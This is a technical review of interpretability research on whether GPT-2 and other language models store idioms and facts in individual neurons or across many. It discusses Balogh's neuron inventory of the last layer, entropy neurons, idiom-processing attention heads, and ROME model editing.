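| Remove the trigger neuron | −4 |
| Remove ten of the 400 later neurons | −0.1 |
| Activate the trigger after "sat upon a" | +4 |
| Keep the trigger but remove all 400 later neurons | −4 |

The first and third experiments make the phrase look localised, and the second makes it look distributed. All these results would be correct if recognising "once upon a" depended on one neuron and producing "time" depended on hundreds. None of these studies tests this hypothesis for a fixed phrase. The community tests couldn't rule it out either, because they leave the later layers running, so the trigger alone could pass all three within layer 2.

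A trigger in an early layer would need careful controls. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, replacing the first feed-forward layer's output at the subject with its average raised the prediction error for the verb by 0.82 nats, which cuts the probability of the right verb to about 44% of its former value. Doing the same to layer 5 had almost no effect. Damage to the first layer can evidently spoil predictions in general, so a researcher should check that removing the supposed trigger leaves "crying over spilt milk" intact. If it does, the researcher could activate the trigger after "sat upon a" and remove increasing random shares of the later neurons. The lead of "time" should shrink gradually if the completion is distributed.

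## Accounting for every neuron in a layer: the named few and the residual population

Most of the searches above start from a phrase, a fact or a group of neurons and leave the rest of the layer unexamined. Peter Balogh instead tried to account for all 3,072 neurons in one layer, the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), he described eight neurons whose activity indicates how much the layer changes its input. In the follow-up, *Darkness Visible*, he assigned roles to 27 neurons and concluded that knowledge is distributed across the other 3,040 or so. These are the layer's residual population, a term unrelated to the residual stream.

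If he is right, this is evidence for case B from a full inventory of a layer instead of a failed ablation. His experiments don't establish that he is, but they show how easily an attribution method can pick out neurons that have little to do with a particular fact.

The last layer is convenient to study because no later layer uses its neurons' outputs. Apart from the final rescaling, these neurons affect the model's output only through their direct contributions to the logits.

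### Splitting the layer's output exactly

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum over neurons, so it can also be written as a sum over groups of neurons:

FFN(h) = Σ_core aᵢvᵢ + Σ_diff aᵢvᵢ + Σ_spec aᵢvᵢ + Σ_rest aᵢvᵢ + b

Here b is a constant vector that GPT-2 adds for every input, and Balogh counts it as part of "the rest". The sum of the groups matched the original output to within 0.00006 in every coordinate. The formula has no separate term for the seven neurons he calls consensus neurons, so "the rest" contains 3,052 neurons including those seven, or 3,045 without them.

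Any grouping of the neurons, even into odd- and even-numbered ones, would reproduce the output just as exactly, so the exactness is no evidence that the groups are meaningful. Whether they are depends on how Balogh chose them and what happens when he removes them.

### How 27 neurons got their roles

For *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and fitted the best linear approximation to the layer. He measured how nonlinear the layer was at each token by how much of the output the approximation missed. He then looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the most linear 25% of tokens and the least linear 5%. Neuron N2123 was active on 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. Seven others, the consensus neurons, were active less often in the second group. N2's rate, for example, fell from 99.1% to 26.1%.

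N2123 was active on 94.7% of tokens where none of the seven was active, and on only 0.5% of tokens where all seven were. None of 1,000 comparison sets, each with seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one, showed a difference close to this large, and an untrained GPT-2 showed no such pattern. The relationship is therefore real, but Balogh overstates it when he calls it a hard if/else rule, because N2 was active on roughly a third of the tokens that activated N2123. He reports that the two neurons are 95.7% mutually exclusive, meaning that 4.3% of the tokens that activate either one activate both. Because N2123 is rarely active, two independent neurons with the same firing rates would be about 89% mutually exclusive.

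In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh grouped 19 more neurons with N2123 by how often they were active when N2123 was strongly active and how often they were active together. He calls these 20 neurons the exception handler. He measured how much zeroing each group worsened the model's performance on 204,800 tokens.

| Group | Neurons | Role according to Balogh | Share of the layer's output when N2123 is strongly active | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
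|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 7 | Each tracks a property of ordinary text, such as lists or concrete references | – | – |
| Core | 5 | Push towards "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| Exception handler (core, differentiators and specialists) | 20 | – | – | +2.1% |

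Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, over the text, of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a 2.1% increase means that this mean probability fell by about 2%. In the earlier preprint, removing the entire layer raised perplexity by 16.9%, so most of the layer's value seems to come from neurons outside the exception handler.

The effects of removing the three groups separately add up to 1.2%, compared with 2.1% for removing them together. The groups may partly compensate for one another, as the neurons do in case C. Balogh reports no comparison with removing 20 random neurons or 20 equally active ones. He also used zero ablation, which is a rough test in GPT-2. The Core neurons are active on at least 90% of the tokens where N2123 is strongly active, so zeroing them there may mostly remove a constant contribution that mean ablation would preserve.

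Zeroing N2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on had no measurable effect. Balogh presents the layer as a short program that branches on N2123, but he says the program describes which neurons are active together and that N2123 doesn't control the others. He compares it to a display that shows the result of a vote.

### Whether the layer helps

The two preprints seem to disagree about whether the layer helps when all seven consensus neurons are active. In *Darkness Visible*, the layer lowered the average probability of the right token by 0.020 in these cases, and Balogh suggests that a model could predict better by skipping the layer there. But in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, removing the layer in these cases raised perplexity by 10.1%, which means the layer was helping.

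Both results can be correct because one averages probabilities and the other averages their logarithms. Suppose the layer lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises that of another from 0.001 to 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but the geometric average rises from 0.03 to 0.09, so perplexity falls to about a third of its former value. A layer that makes predictions less confident in this way lowers the log probability of the correct token slightly when the model is right and raises it a lot when the model is badly wrong. Skipping the layer would make the model more confident but raise its perplexity.

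### How often N2123 is active

The preprints also give different figures for how often N2123 is active, although both use about 500,000 tokens from the same Wikipedia dataset.

| Threshold | *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3% of tokens | 70.9% of tokens |
| 1.0 | 6.2% of tokens | 11.3% of tokens |

The preprints' results at the lower threshold may differ because Balogh used the activation itself in the earlier one and its absolute value in the later one. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is slightly negative for negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.17. If N2123's activation is often between −0.17 and −0.1, the neuron counts as active in those cases only when the absolute value is used.

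This can't explain the gap at 1.0, since GELU never reaches −1. *Darkness Visible* also describes a large cluster of activations near 0.3, but in the earlier preprint only 13.1% of tokens had an activation above 0.01. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong, unless the samples of text were very different. The error wouldn't change the measured effects of ablation, because Balogh zeroed the neurons on every token. But it could change the groups' shares of the output, since those depend on which tokens count as strongly activating N2123.

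### Testing the layer for facts

To test whether the residual population stores facts, Balogh used 160 factual prompts in 15 categories. For each prompt, he added up the neurons' contributions, starting with the largest outputs, and used the output matrix to convert the sum into a ranking of next tokens. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. When he added the output vectors without scaling them by their activations, the right answer never reached the top ten.

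| Prompt (shortened) | Target | Baseline rank in the model | Rank from the residual population alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100 degrees" | "C" | 3 | 1 |
| "300,000 km per" | "second" | 1 | 1 |
| "France is" | "Paris" | 5 | 6,092 |
| "blue" | "whale" | 1 | 26,557 |
| "language of Germany" | "German" | 4 | 45,848 |

Balogh's explanation is that the layer can pick the answer when the context leaves few options. After "100 degrees", only a few units are likely, while very many words can follow "France is". These examples fit the explanation, but "whale" doesn't, because the model already ranked it first and the residual population still placed it below half the vocabulary. The median rank of the right answer was about 1,900 out of some 50,000 tokens, so the sum leaned towards it for a typical prompt. However, common words might rank that high after any prompt, which Balogh could check by scoring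 each answer on the other prompts.

The test is also so strict that a layer can fail it and still contribute to a fact. Suppose that "Paris" and "now" both have a logit of 12 before the layer, and that 6,000 unrelated tokens have a logit of 0. The layer then adds 2 to "Paris", nothing to "now" and 3 to each unrelated token. Afterwards, "Paris" leads by 2 entirely because of the layer, yet it ranks 6,001st in the layer's own contribution. It would be better to measure how much the layer adds to the target's lead over the closest competing tokens.

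Balogh applied integrated gradients, the attribution method behind "knowledge neurons", to the last layer on 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-ranked neurons were among his 27 named ones, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the named neurons recurred in at least 16 of the 20 prompts. He argues that these neurons influence the answer without storing it, because neurons that stored particular facts should differ between "Paris" and "Jupiter". He admits that chance is too weak a baseline, because attribution selects influential neurons and the named ones are influential by design, so the recurrence is better evidence. But the other 12.7 neurons in the average top 20 were unnamed and seem more likely to store facts, and Balogh doesn't report whether they recurred too.

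Balogh then zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt, which raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell noticeably for only one. He concludes that the neurons push the output towards common function words, so removing them makes the right answer more likely. He calls them routing neurons and compares them to road signs, which affect where drivers go without containing the destination. He extends the argument to ROME, a method of editing facts through feed-forward weights, but doesn't test any edits.

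The increase also casts doubt on how closely the experiment follows the original method, which keeps only neurons with positive scores. If Balogh ranked neurons by the size of their scores regardless of sign, his top 20 would include neurons that work against the answer, and removing those would raise the answer's probability. *Darkness Visible* doesn't specify whether he did this. In a smaller test, he copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's. None of the five attempts transferred the capital, but Balogh treats the test only as an illustration because it is so small.

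### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, which examined the same layer two years earlier, gives another explanation for four of the neurons in Balogh's exception handler. It identifies N2123, N2910, N584 and N2378 as "entropy neurons", which mainly change how confident the model is. Neither of Balogh's preprints cites this work.

The output vector of an entropy neuron is long but points almost entirely in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about 12 such directions out of 768. The neuron therefore adds little to any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream longer. The final rescaling divides by roughly that length, so all the logits shrink together. If the neuron doubles the length, a token that led its only competitor by 4 logits now leads by 2, and its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

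To test this mechanism, the researchers set neurons to their average activations, once with the rescaling factor free to change and once with it held at its original value. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the rescaling accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

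This could explain why Balogh's five Core neurons, which include N2123 and N2910, supply over half of the output but hardly affect perplexity. It also casts doubt on some of his labels, such as his description of N584 and N2378 as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates. If most of their effect comes from the rescaling, we can learn little about what they do from the words their output vectors seem to favour or suppress.

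Entropy neurons might also account for part of the 8-point rise. When the researchers capped N2378 at its average activation, the model became more confident on repeated text, and the entropy of its predictions fell by up to 70%. Removing such a neuron should raise the probability of any answer already well ahead, whether or not it is a fact. But this explanation is incomplete, because N2910 is the only one of the four also among Balogh's eight recurring neurons. Capping N584 or N2123 in the same way made the model slightly less confident. Repeating Balogh's knockout with the rescaling factor held fixed would show how much of the rise depends on rescaling.

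Counting how often the model's answer changes would also help, since confidence can shift without changing which word is most probable. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) sets entropy neurons to their average values and counts how often a model switches between an answer from memory and one copied from the prompt.

Other GPT-2 models also have neurons with broad effects. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports entropy neurons in a version of GPT-2 Small from a separate training run, where they also leave the order of the candidates mostly unchanged. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that were always active and seemed to act as a general regulator. These studies support Balogh's view that a neuron can matter for many facts without storing any of them, but they don't test his division of the layer into 27 named neurons and a residual population.

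### What the residual population might contain

The residual population consists of the neurons that Balogh did not give a role. Consensus neurons had to be active on more than 75% of tokens, and he chose the other named neurons for how they behave when N2123 is strongly active. A neuron that responded only to "once upon a" could not have qualified. If the phrase occurs 10 times in a million tokens, the neuron would have been active about five times in his sample of 512,000. The residual population could therefore contain thousands of neurons that each complete one phrase, as in case A, and his inventory would look the same. Any neuron like the one Geva and colleagues found for "in large part" would be among them.

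Balogh could help clarify this by reporting, for the 18 prompts that succeeded, how many neurons he had to add before the answer reached the top ten. If ten neurons were enough to put "C" first, the completion would look localised within the layer, whereas a gradual rise in the rank of "C" as 2,000 neurons were added would suggest that it is distributed. But he ranked the neurons by output size regardless of the target, as Haviv and colleagues did, so the crucial ones might come late in the order.

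Balogh also tracked the predictions for 12 prompts as he added the groups one by one. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already favoured "moon" before the layer. Adding the Core shifted the prediction towards "the", the Differentiators suppressed wrong candidates, and the residual population brought "moon" back. Ten of the 12 prompts followed this pattern. But the neurons all act at once, and their contributions have the same sum in any order. If he had added the residual population first, it might have strengthened "moon", and the Core might then have weakened it. The result shows that the groups shift the prediction in different directions, but not that one group corrects another.

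Balogh's claim that knowledge is distributed across the residual population is also in tension with his claim that the layer doesn't retrieve facts and only amplifies or suppresses what is already in the residual stream. If the second claim is right, this layer stores few facts in any form, and its residual population is the wrong place to look for distributed storage. He may instead have found that the layer makes many small adjustments to an answer that comes from elsewhere.

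### One layer of one small model

The last layer is an unlikely place for stored phrases, because the idioms that Haviv and colleagues tested seemed to depend mostly on earlier layers. In Qwen3-8B, *ACE* found relatively low activation in the final layers and concluded that they produce the output rather than store knowledge. Balogh also used factual prompts, not idioms. His closest example to a fixed phrase is "Abraham" followed by "Lincoln". The model already favours "Lincoln" after its first layer, and the last feed-forward layer makes it slightly less confident in that word.

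Balogh's automatic search was not sensitive enough to support his claim that no other layer has a comparable structure. In each layer, he looked for neurons that are active on the same tokens, measuring overlap as the number of tokens that activate both neurons divided by the number that activate at least one. The highest overlap he found in any earlier layer was 0.384, compared with 0.998 in the known Core. But the same search missed the Core when he ran it on the last layer, where the highest overlap it found was 0.123, so it could also have missed similar groups in other layers.

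The results for larger models are also inconclusive. Balogh reports that the pattern doesn't replicate cleanly in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, but he looked at neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron numbers don't correspond between these models, because each model learned its weights separately. In GPT-2 Medium he also tested layer 11 of 24, even though his theory predicts the structure in the last layer. A fair test would repeat the whole search in each model. Balogh suggests that the pattern may occur only in small models, which have fewer neurons.

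Balogh's labels for the neurons come from a single source of text, and his own earlier study of six models shows why that is risky. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) describes how he first thought that function words determined whether a layer needed its nonlinear step. He then listed the tokens in Wikipedia text that seemed to need it most. The same tokens' scores had a correlation of only 0.041 in other Wikipedia articles and −0.062 in fiction, so he abandoned the explanation. A label such as "argument structure" for one of the consensus neurons needs the same check on other text. The study also suggests that last layers can be unusual. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the last feed-forward layer with a linear map raised perplexity by 12.3%, compared with 1.6% for the layer where the replacement had the least effect.

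All three papers are preprints by a single author. As of October 2026, the 27-neuron account appears to have no independent replication or published reply.

### Whether the knowledge comes from attention

Balogh concludes that factual knowledge reaches the last feed-forward layer through attention. His direct evidence is that ablating attention heads lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.4 points on average, while zeroing the attributed neurons raised it. This drop is small and doesn't show where the heads got the information.

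The residual stream that enters the last feed-forward layer also contains the outputs of the eleven feed-forward layers below it. If "moon" is already the leading candidate at that point, one of those layers may have made it the leader. In one of Balogh's examples, "moon" overtakes "planet" in the feed-forward layer just before the last. His experiments therefore can't distinguish whether attention or an earlier feed-forward layer supplied a fact. To tell the two apart, he would have to remove attention heads and earlier feed-forward layers individually and measure how much the target's lead shrinks each time.

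## Checking the attention heads: how an idiom's meaning is assembled

Balogh's experiments could not separate attention's contribution to a fact from that of earlier feed-forward layers. For idioms, two studies from 2025 intervened on attention directly. But both examined the meaning a model assigns to an idiom, not whether it can complete the phrase.

### Completing an idiom and knowing what it means

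A model completes an idiom if it predicts "bucket" after "kick the", and it represents the figurative meaning if it treats a sentence containing "kick the bucket" as one about a death. Kim and colleagues tested the two abilities separately, first prompting models for an idiom's last word and then prompting them to pick its meaning from five options. A model had to pick the right meaning three times, with the options in a different order each time, so pure guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

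| Model and language | Idioms completed | Right meaning, completed idioms | Right meaning, other idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 67% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 26% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, English | 74% | 93% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Turkish | 22% | 54% | 44% |

GPT-4o identified the meaning of nine in ten English idioms that it failed to complete, while Qwen2.5 failed to identify the meaning of nearly half the Turkish idioms that it could complete. Some of the meanings can be worked out from the words, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the model had memorized the idiom. The models' completion rates aren't comparable, because Qwen2.5 passed if the target was among its top five candidates, whereas GPT-4o had to produce it in at least one of five attempts.

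A model also uses the two abilities at different positions in the text. It has to predict "bucket" at "the", but it can't settle on the figurative meaning until it reads "bucket" or a later word. IdioMem, the dataset of 814 idioms, tests only the prediction.

Both abilities depend on attention heads. A feed-forward layer processes one position at a time, so at "the" it can use "kick" only if an attention head has already brought information from there. Ablating only feed-forward neurons may reveal those that use this information but miss the head that delivered it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes the same division of labour within single words that the tokeniser splits into two to six pieces. In twelve models, a few attention heads in layer 1 carry a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last one, and the layer's feed-forward part combines the two. An idiom could work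 the same way, with whole words in place of pieces.

### Knocking out layers while a model reads an idiom

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, put 245 idioms with a plausible literal meaning into sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If a model continues with "old" or "sick", it has presumably processed the idiom figuratively, and if it continues with "angry", literally.

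To find such words for every idiom, they used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write two paraphrases, here "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative words are the 20 next words that the larger model favoured most after the first paraphrase compared with the second, and the literal words are the 20 it favoured most after the second compared with the first. F and L are the total probabilities of the figurative and literal words. The lists are rather rough. For "up the creek", the figurative words include "new", "long" and "day".

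The main experiments used Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. To knock out a single attention or feed-forward layer, the researchers replaced its output at all of the idiom's tokens with its average over the idiom sentences. Knocking out the feed-forward part of layers 0 to 2 lowered F substantially and raised L. Knocking out attention in layers 0 to 3 did the same, most clearly in layer 1, where F fell by 0.30 and L rose by 0.16. From layer 4 onwards, neither kind of knockout had much effect. Two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B also depended on their early layers.

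Knocking out the feed-forward part of layer 0 did comparable damage to the idioms and to the paraphrases, which contain no idiom, so its effect is not specific to idioms. Layer 0 resembles case D, the neuron that every prediction depends on. Doing the same in layer 1 damaged the paraphrases significantly less than the idioms.

Oh and colleagues conclude that early attention binds the words together, early feed-forward layers turn the result into the figurative meaning, and both suppress the literal one. But the rise in L is weak evidence of suppression, because L can also rise just because F falls. Suppose F is 0.50 and L is 0.25, and a knockout lowers F to 0.20 without favouring any of the other words. Those words now share a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.50, so L rises to 0.40. The fall of 0.30 in F and the rise of 0.15 in L almost exactly match what the researchers measured for attention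 in layer 1, though this example involves no suppression.

Their results with a preceding sentence are stronger evidence. When that sentence favoured the figurative reading, knocking out early attention raised L by up to 0.48, while F fell by at most 0.33 in any layer. Redistribution can't raise L by more than F falls, so the knockout must have shifted probability specifically towards the literal words.

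The model retrieved the figurative meaning even when the sentence favoured the literal one, as in "The vending machine ate his coins". Knocking out the feed-forward part of layer 1 still lowered F by 0.33. Knocking out attention in layers 3 to 7 raised F and lowered L, which suggests that these layers use the context to correct a figurative meaning the model has already retrieved.

### Twenty heads, and two routes to the answer

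The researchers also knocked out attention heads one at a time and selected the 20 whose removal most consistently lowered F and raised L. Eight of these "idiomatic heads" are in layer 0, six are in layer 1, and only two are above layer 3. To test whether these heads and the early feed-forward layers could produce the figurative reading, they copied the activations of these components from the idiom sentence into the literal paraphrase. On average, F rose by 0.17 and L fell by 0.29, while copying the activations of random components changed almost nothing.

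The standard deviation of the change in F was 0.49, so the effect must have been absent or reversed for many idioms. The comparison is also easier to pass because 16 of the 20 random heads are in layer 4 or above, where knocking out attention at the idiom's tokens makes little difference. Random heads from layers 0 to 3 would have been a fairer test.

If early layers retrieve the figurative meaning, a model still needs a way to keep the literal one, in case someone actually kicked a bucket. Oh and colleagues looked for it by tracing two routes from the idiom to the final prediction. One passes through the next word, "because", and the other goes directly to the last position. To test the route through "because", they replaced the residual stream at that word with the one from a paraphrase. To test the direct route, they replaced the residual stream at the idiom and restored "because" to its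 original state.

| Route changed | Paraphrase used | Largest change in F | Largest change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The researchers describe the route through "because" as figurative and the direct route as literal. The literal reading does seem to depend mainly on the direct route, since replacing the literal information there lowered L by 0.25, compared with 0.09 on the route through "because". But replacing the figurative information lowered F by 0.10 on each route, so the figurative reading may well use both.

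### Path patching on "a piece of cake"

Knocking out a head shows that it matters, but not which word it gets its information from. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) traced individual connections in Gemma 2 2B. An attention head compares a *query* vector from the current position with a *key* vector from each earlier position. The better they match, the more of the earlier position's *value* vector the head adds to the current position. The query, key and value can each depend on a different earlier part of the model.

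The method, path patching, works like this for "a piece of cake":

1. Run the model on "That was a piece of cake", on "That was easy", and on "That was a slice of cake", which keeps the grammar and the literal sense but isn't an idiom.
2. Compare the residual streams at the last token by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. By layer 4, the idiom's similarity to "That was easy" is about 0.6, while variants such as "slice of cake" stay below about 0.45.
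3. Working back from layer 4, take one connection at a time, such as the one from "piece" to a certain head's key, and replace what passes along it with what passed along it in the "slice" sentence.
4. If the similarity to "That was easy" changes by less than a threshold, here 0.005, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the connection and count it as part of the circuit.
5. Repeat with "chunk" for "piece" and with "cupcake" and "pie" for "cake", then merge the circuits.

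Gomes adapted this method from an existing algorithm that measures changes in the final output. He measured at a middle layer because the next word may not show whether the model has processed the idiom's meaning. He also kept connections whose replacement raised the similarity, since these might work against the figurative reading. He found few of them, and their effects were small.

In the resulting circuit, heads move information between the idiom's words in layers 0 to 2, but "piece of cake" becomes closer to "easy" than its variants are only at layer 3. The conversion to the idiomatic meaning therefore seems to happen within the position of "cake", after the heads have combined information from the words. A feed-forward layer could do this, but Gomes left processing within a single position out of his analysis.

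Across eight idioms, all but one of the heads he found act at the idiom's last word. The exception acts at "of" in "piece of cake". This limits what we can learn from the circuits about completion, because the model has to predict "cake" one word earlier, at "of".

### Why a shared head doesn't hold a phrase

Some heads mattered for more than one idiom. Head 0 in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight, and patching it lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20. All six have a verb or preposition, then "the" or "your", then a noun, as in "kicked the bucket" and "under the weather". The other two, "a piece of cake" and "rocket science", lack this pattern. The head might therefore only connect a noun to the verb or preposition that governs it, whether or not the phrase is an idiom.

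Gomes measured how well queries and keys match in this head, and the results are evidence against that explanation. The rows show the word that supplies the query, and the columns show the word that supplies the key.

| | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

A head that responded only to grammar would match "missed" with "bucket" about as well as "kicked" with "bucket". Gomes concludes that each idiom has its own direction and that there is no general idiom direction. However, the match isn't exclusive to the idiom, because "kicked" still scored 66 on average when "buckets" or "pail" replaced "bucket". Scores for familiar literal phrases, such as "opened the door", would show whether the head responds differently to idioms than to other words that often occur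 together.

Part of the link between "kicked" and "bucket" may well be in this head's weights, since they determine which vectors match. But the head uses the same weights for at least five other idioms, so removing it would damage those too. The vectors it compares also depend on the words themselves and on what earlier layers have added. Copying information about "kicked" to the position of "bucket" doesn't produce the meaning "died" either. Some later step has to supply that.

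Earlier layers can also strengthen the match, an effect that Gomes calls augmented reception. In "kicked the bucket", replacing "the" with "a" or "this" changed the query at "bucket", which changed how strongly heads in layers 1 and 2 attended to "kicked". Information about "the" had already reached "bucket" and made these later heads attend more strongly to the rest of the idiom. Gomes studied eight idioms in one model and chose the thresholds partly by eye, so the effect needs to be confirmed with other idioms and models.

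### Idioms in translation

Translation shows meaning more directly, because a model that has memorised an idiom's meaning can express it in other words. In *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, Dankers (2025) ran sentences containing 1,482 English idioms through translation models for seven European languages. The models translated 76 to 82% of the figurative uses word for word. Even a model that knows an idiom's meaning may translate it literally. In April 2025, GPT-4o mini translated "chickens came home to roost" literally into Dutch, then identified the mistake when Dankers asked about it.

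When the translation models paraphrased an idiom, its words attended more to one another and less to the rest of the sentence, which fits Gomes's account. Dankers then took the idiom's vectors and removed the directions that best separated paraphrased idioms from literal phrases. Depending on the language, this turned 27 to 40% of the paraphrases into word-for-word translations. But removing directions that predict how common the words are had nearly the same effect, changing 27 to 34%. Paraphrases are evidently easy to disrupt, and the experiment doesn't isolate a representation of figurative meaning.

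Dankers also concludes that the memory of an idiom is spread over many layers. As the translation models read a sentence, the vectors of paraphrased idioms gradually grew more distinct from those of literal phrases, and no single layer stood out. This shows that several layers alter the vectors, but not that each one stores part of the idiom. She tested more directly where memories are stored in an experiment without idioms. She trained four 12-layer models on twelve classification tasks in which 15% of the labels were wrong, so the models had to memorise the exceptions. Replacing a single layer with one from a model that hadn't learned the wrong labels rarely undid the memorisation. Replacing the bottom six layers was more effective at undoing it than replacing the top six.

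Dankers concludes that many layers cooperate, with the lower ones more important. But she analysed the mislabelled examples as a group, and notes that individual examples could be more localised. If each of twelve examples depended on a different layer, exchanging one layer would undo only one of them, and the group would look distributed even though each example depended on a single layer.

### From layers and heads to neurons

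The strongest evidence here that feed-forward layers help assemble an idiom's meaning is the knockout experiment by Oh and colleagues, but it doesn't show how many neurons are involved. Each knockout replaced the output of a whole layer, which in Llama 3.2 1B has 8,192 neurons, so the result would be the same whether ten of them supplied the figurative meaning or all 8,192 did. The results on attention heads don't show the number either. If a head carries "once" to the position of "a", removing that head could destroy the prediction of "time" whether one neuron or 400 turn the signal into the word.

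To count the neurons behind a completion, a researcher could record every attention head's output at "a" in "once upon a", hold those outputs fixed, and then remove more and more feed-forward neurons. Any drop in the lead of "time" over other possible next words would then come from the removed neurons and the feed-forward layers that depend on them, because the attention heads could neither compensate for the loss nor add to it.

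## Editing a stored association, and what success says about its location

Removing neurons tests whether a model needs them for an answer. Researchers can also rewrite a layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer, such as "Paris" instead of "Seattle" for the location of the Space Needle. If a small change to one feed-forward layer is enough, that is only weak evidence that the layer stored "Seattle", because experiments since 2023 have shown that the same change often works in many other places.

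### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced both a way to choose the layer and a way to edit it. They chose the layer by causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal states at every token and layer.
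2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded state, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers run as normal.

A state's effect is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the second run to the third. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall the fact at the subject's last token, and that attention later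 copies it to the end of the prompt.

### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a layer's output matrix W as a memory. The columns of W are the neurons' output vectors. In ROME, the key is the activations of all the layer's neurons together and the value is the layer's whole output, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value.

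To obtain the key k\*, they average the activations at the subject's last token over 50 random preceding texts. To obtain the new value v\*, they search for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" while changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. They then replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly the neurons are active in general and which ones are active together. Multiplying the key by C⁻¹ moves the edit towards neurons that are rarely active on other text, which limits the damage to other memories. Λ is a single vector, so the output vector of neuron i changes by

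Δvᵢ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵢ

In other words, every output vector moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to the neuron's entry in the transformed key.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the residual stream has two coordinates, one for "Seattle" and one for "Paris". For the Space Needle, the neurons' activations are 2 and 1. Neuron 1 has the output vector (2, 0) and neuron 2 has (0, 0), so the layer's output is (4, 0) and neuron 1 supplies all of it. The new value is (0, 4). On ordinary text, the neurons' squared activations average 4 and 0.25, and the product of the two activations averages zero. The transformed key is then (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), and Λ = (−4, 4)/5 = (−0.8, 0.8).

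| | Activation | Entry in C⁻¹k\* | Output vector before | Change | Output vector after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) | (3.2, 0.8) |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 4 | (0, 0) | (−3.2, 3.2) | (−3.2, 3.2) | (−3.2, 3.2) |

The contributions now add up to (0, 4), so the edit has worked, but neuron 1, which held the whole association, still favours "Seattle" by 2.4. Neuron 2 played no part in the association, but its output vector changed eight times as much because it is less active on other text. The formula uses the layer's total output, Wk\*, and not each neuron's contribution to it. With the same key, C and total output, ROME would therefore make the same changes whether one neuron or 400 had supplied the old answer. ROME selects a layer at most, and spreads the change over that layer's neurons (6,400 in GPT-2 XL).

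Forcing the edit into one neuron wouldn't locate the fact either, because any neuron that is active on the subject would work. Adding (−2, 2) to neuron 1's output vector alone gives the right total, and so does adding (−4, 4) to neuron 2's. The choice of neuron matters only for the other text on which that neuron is active.

### What the first edits achieved

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements they compiled for the purpose. They counted how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, both on the original prompt and on paraphrases, and how often it still preferred the right answer for similar subjects. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

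| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Right answer preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
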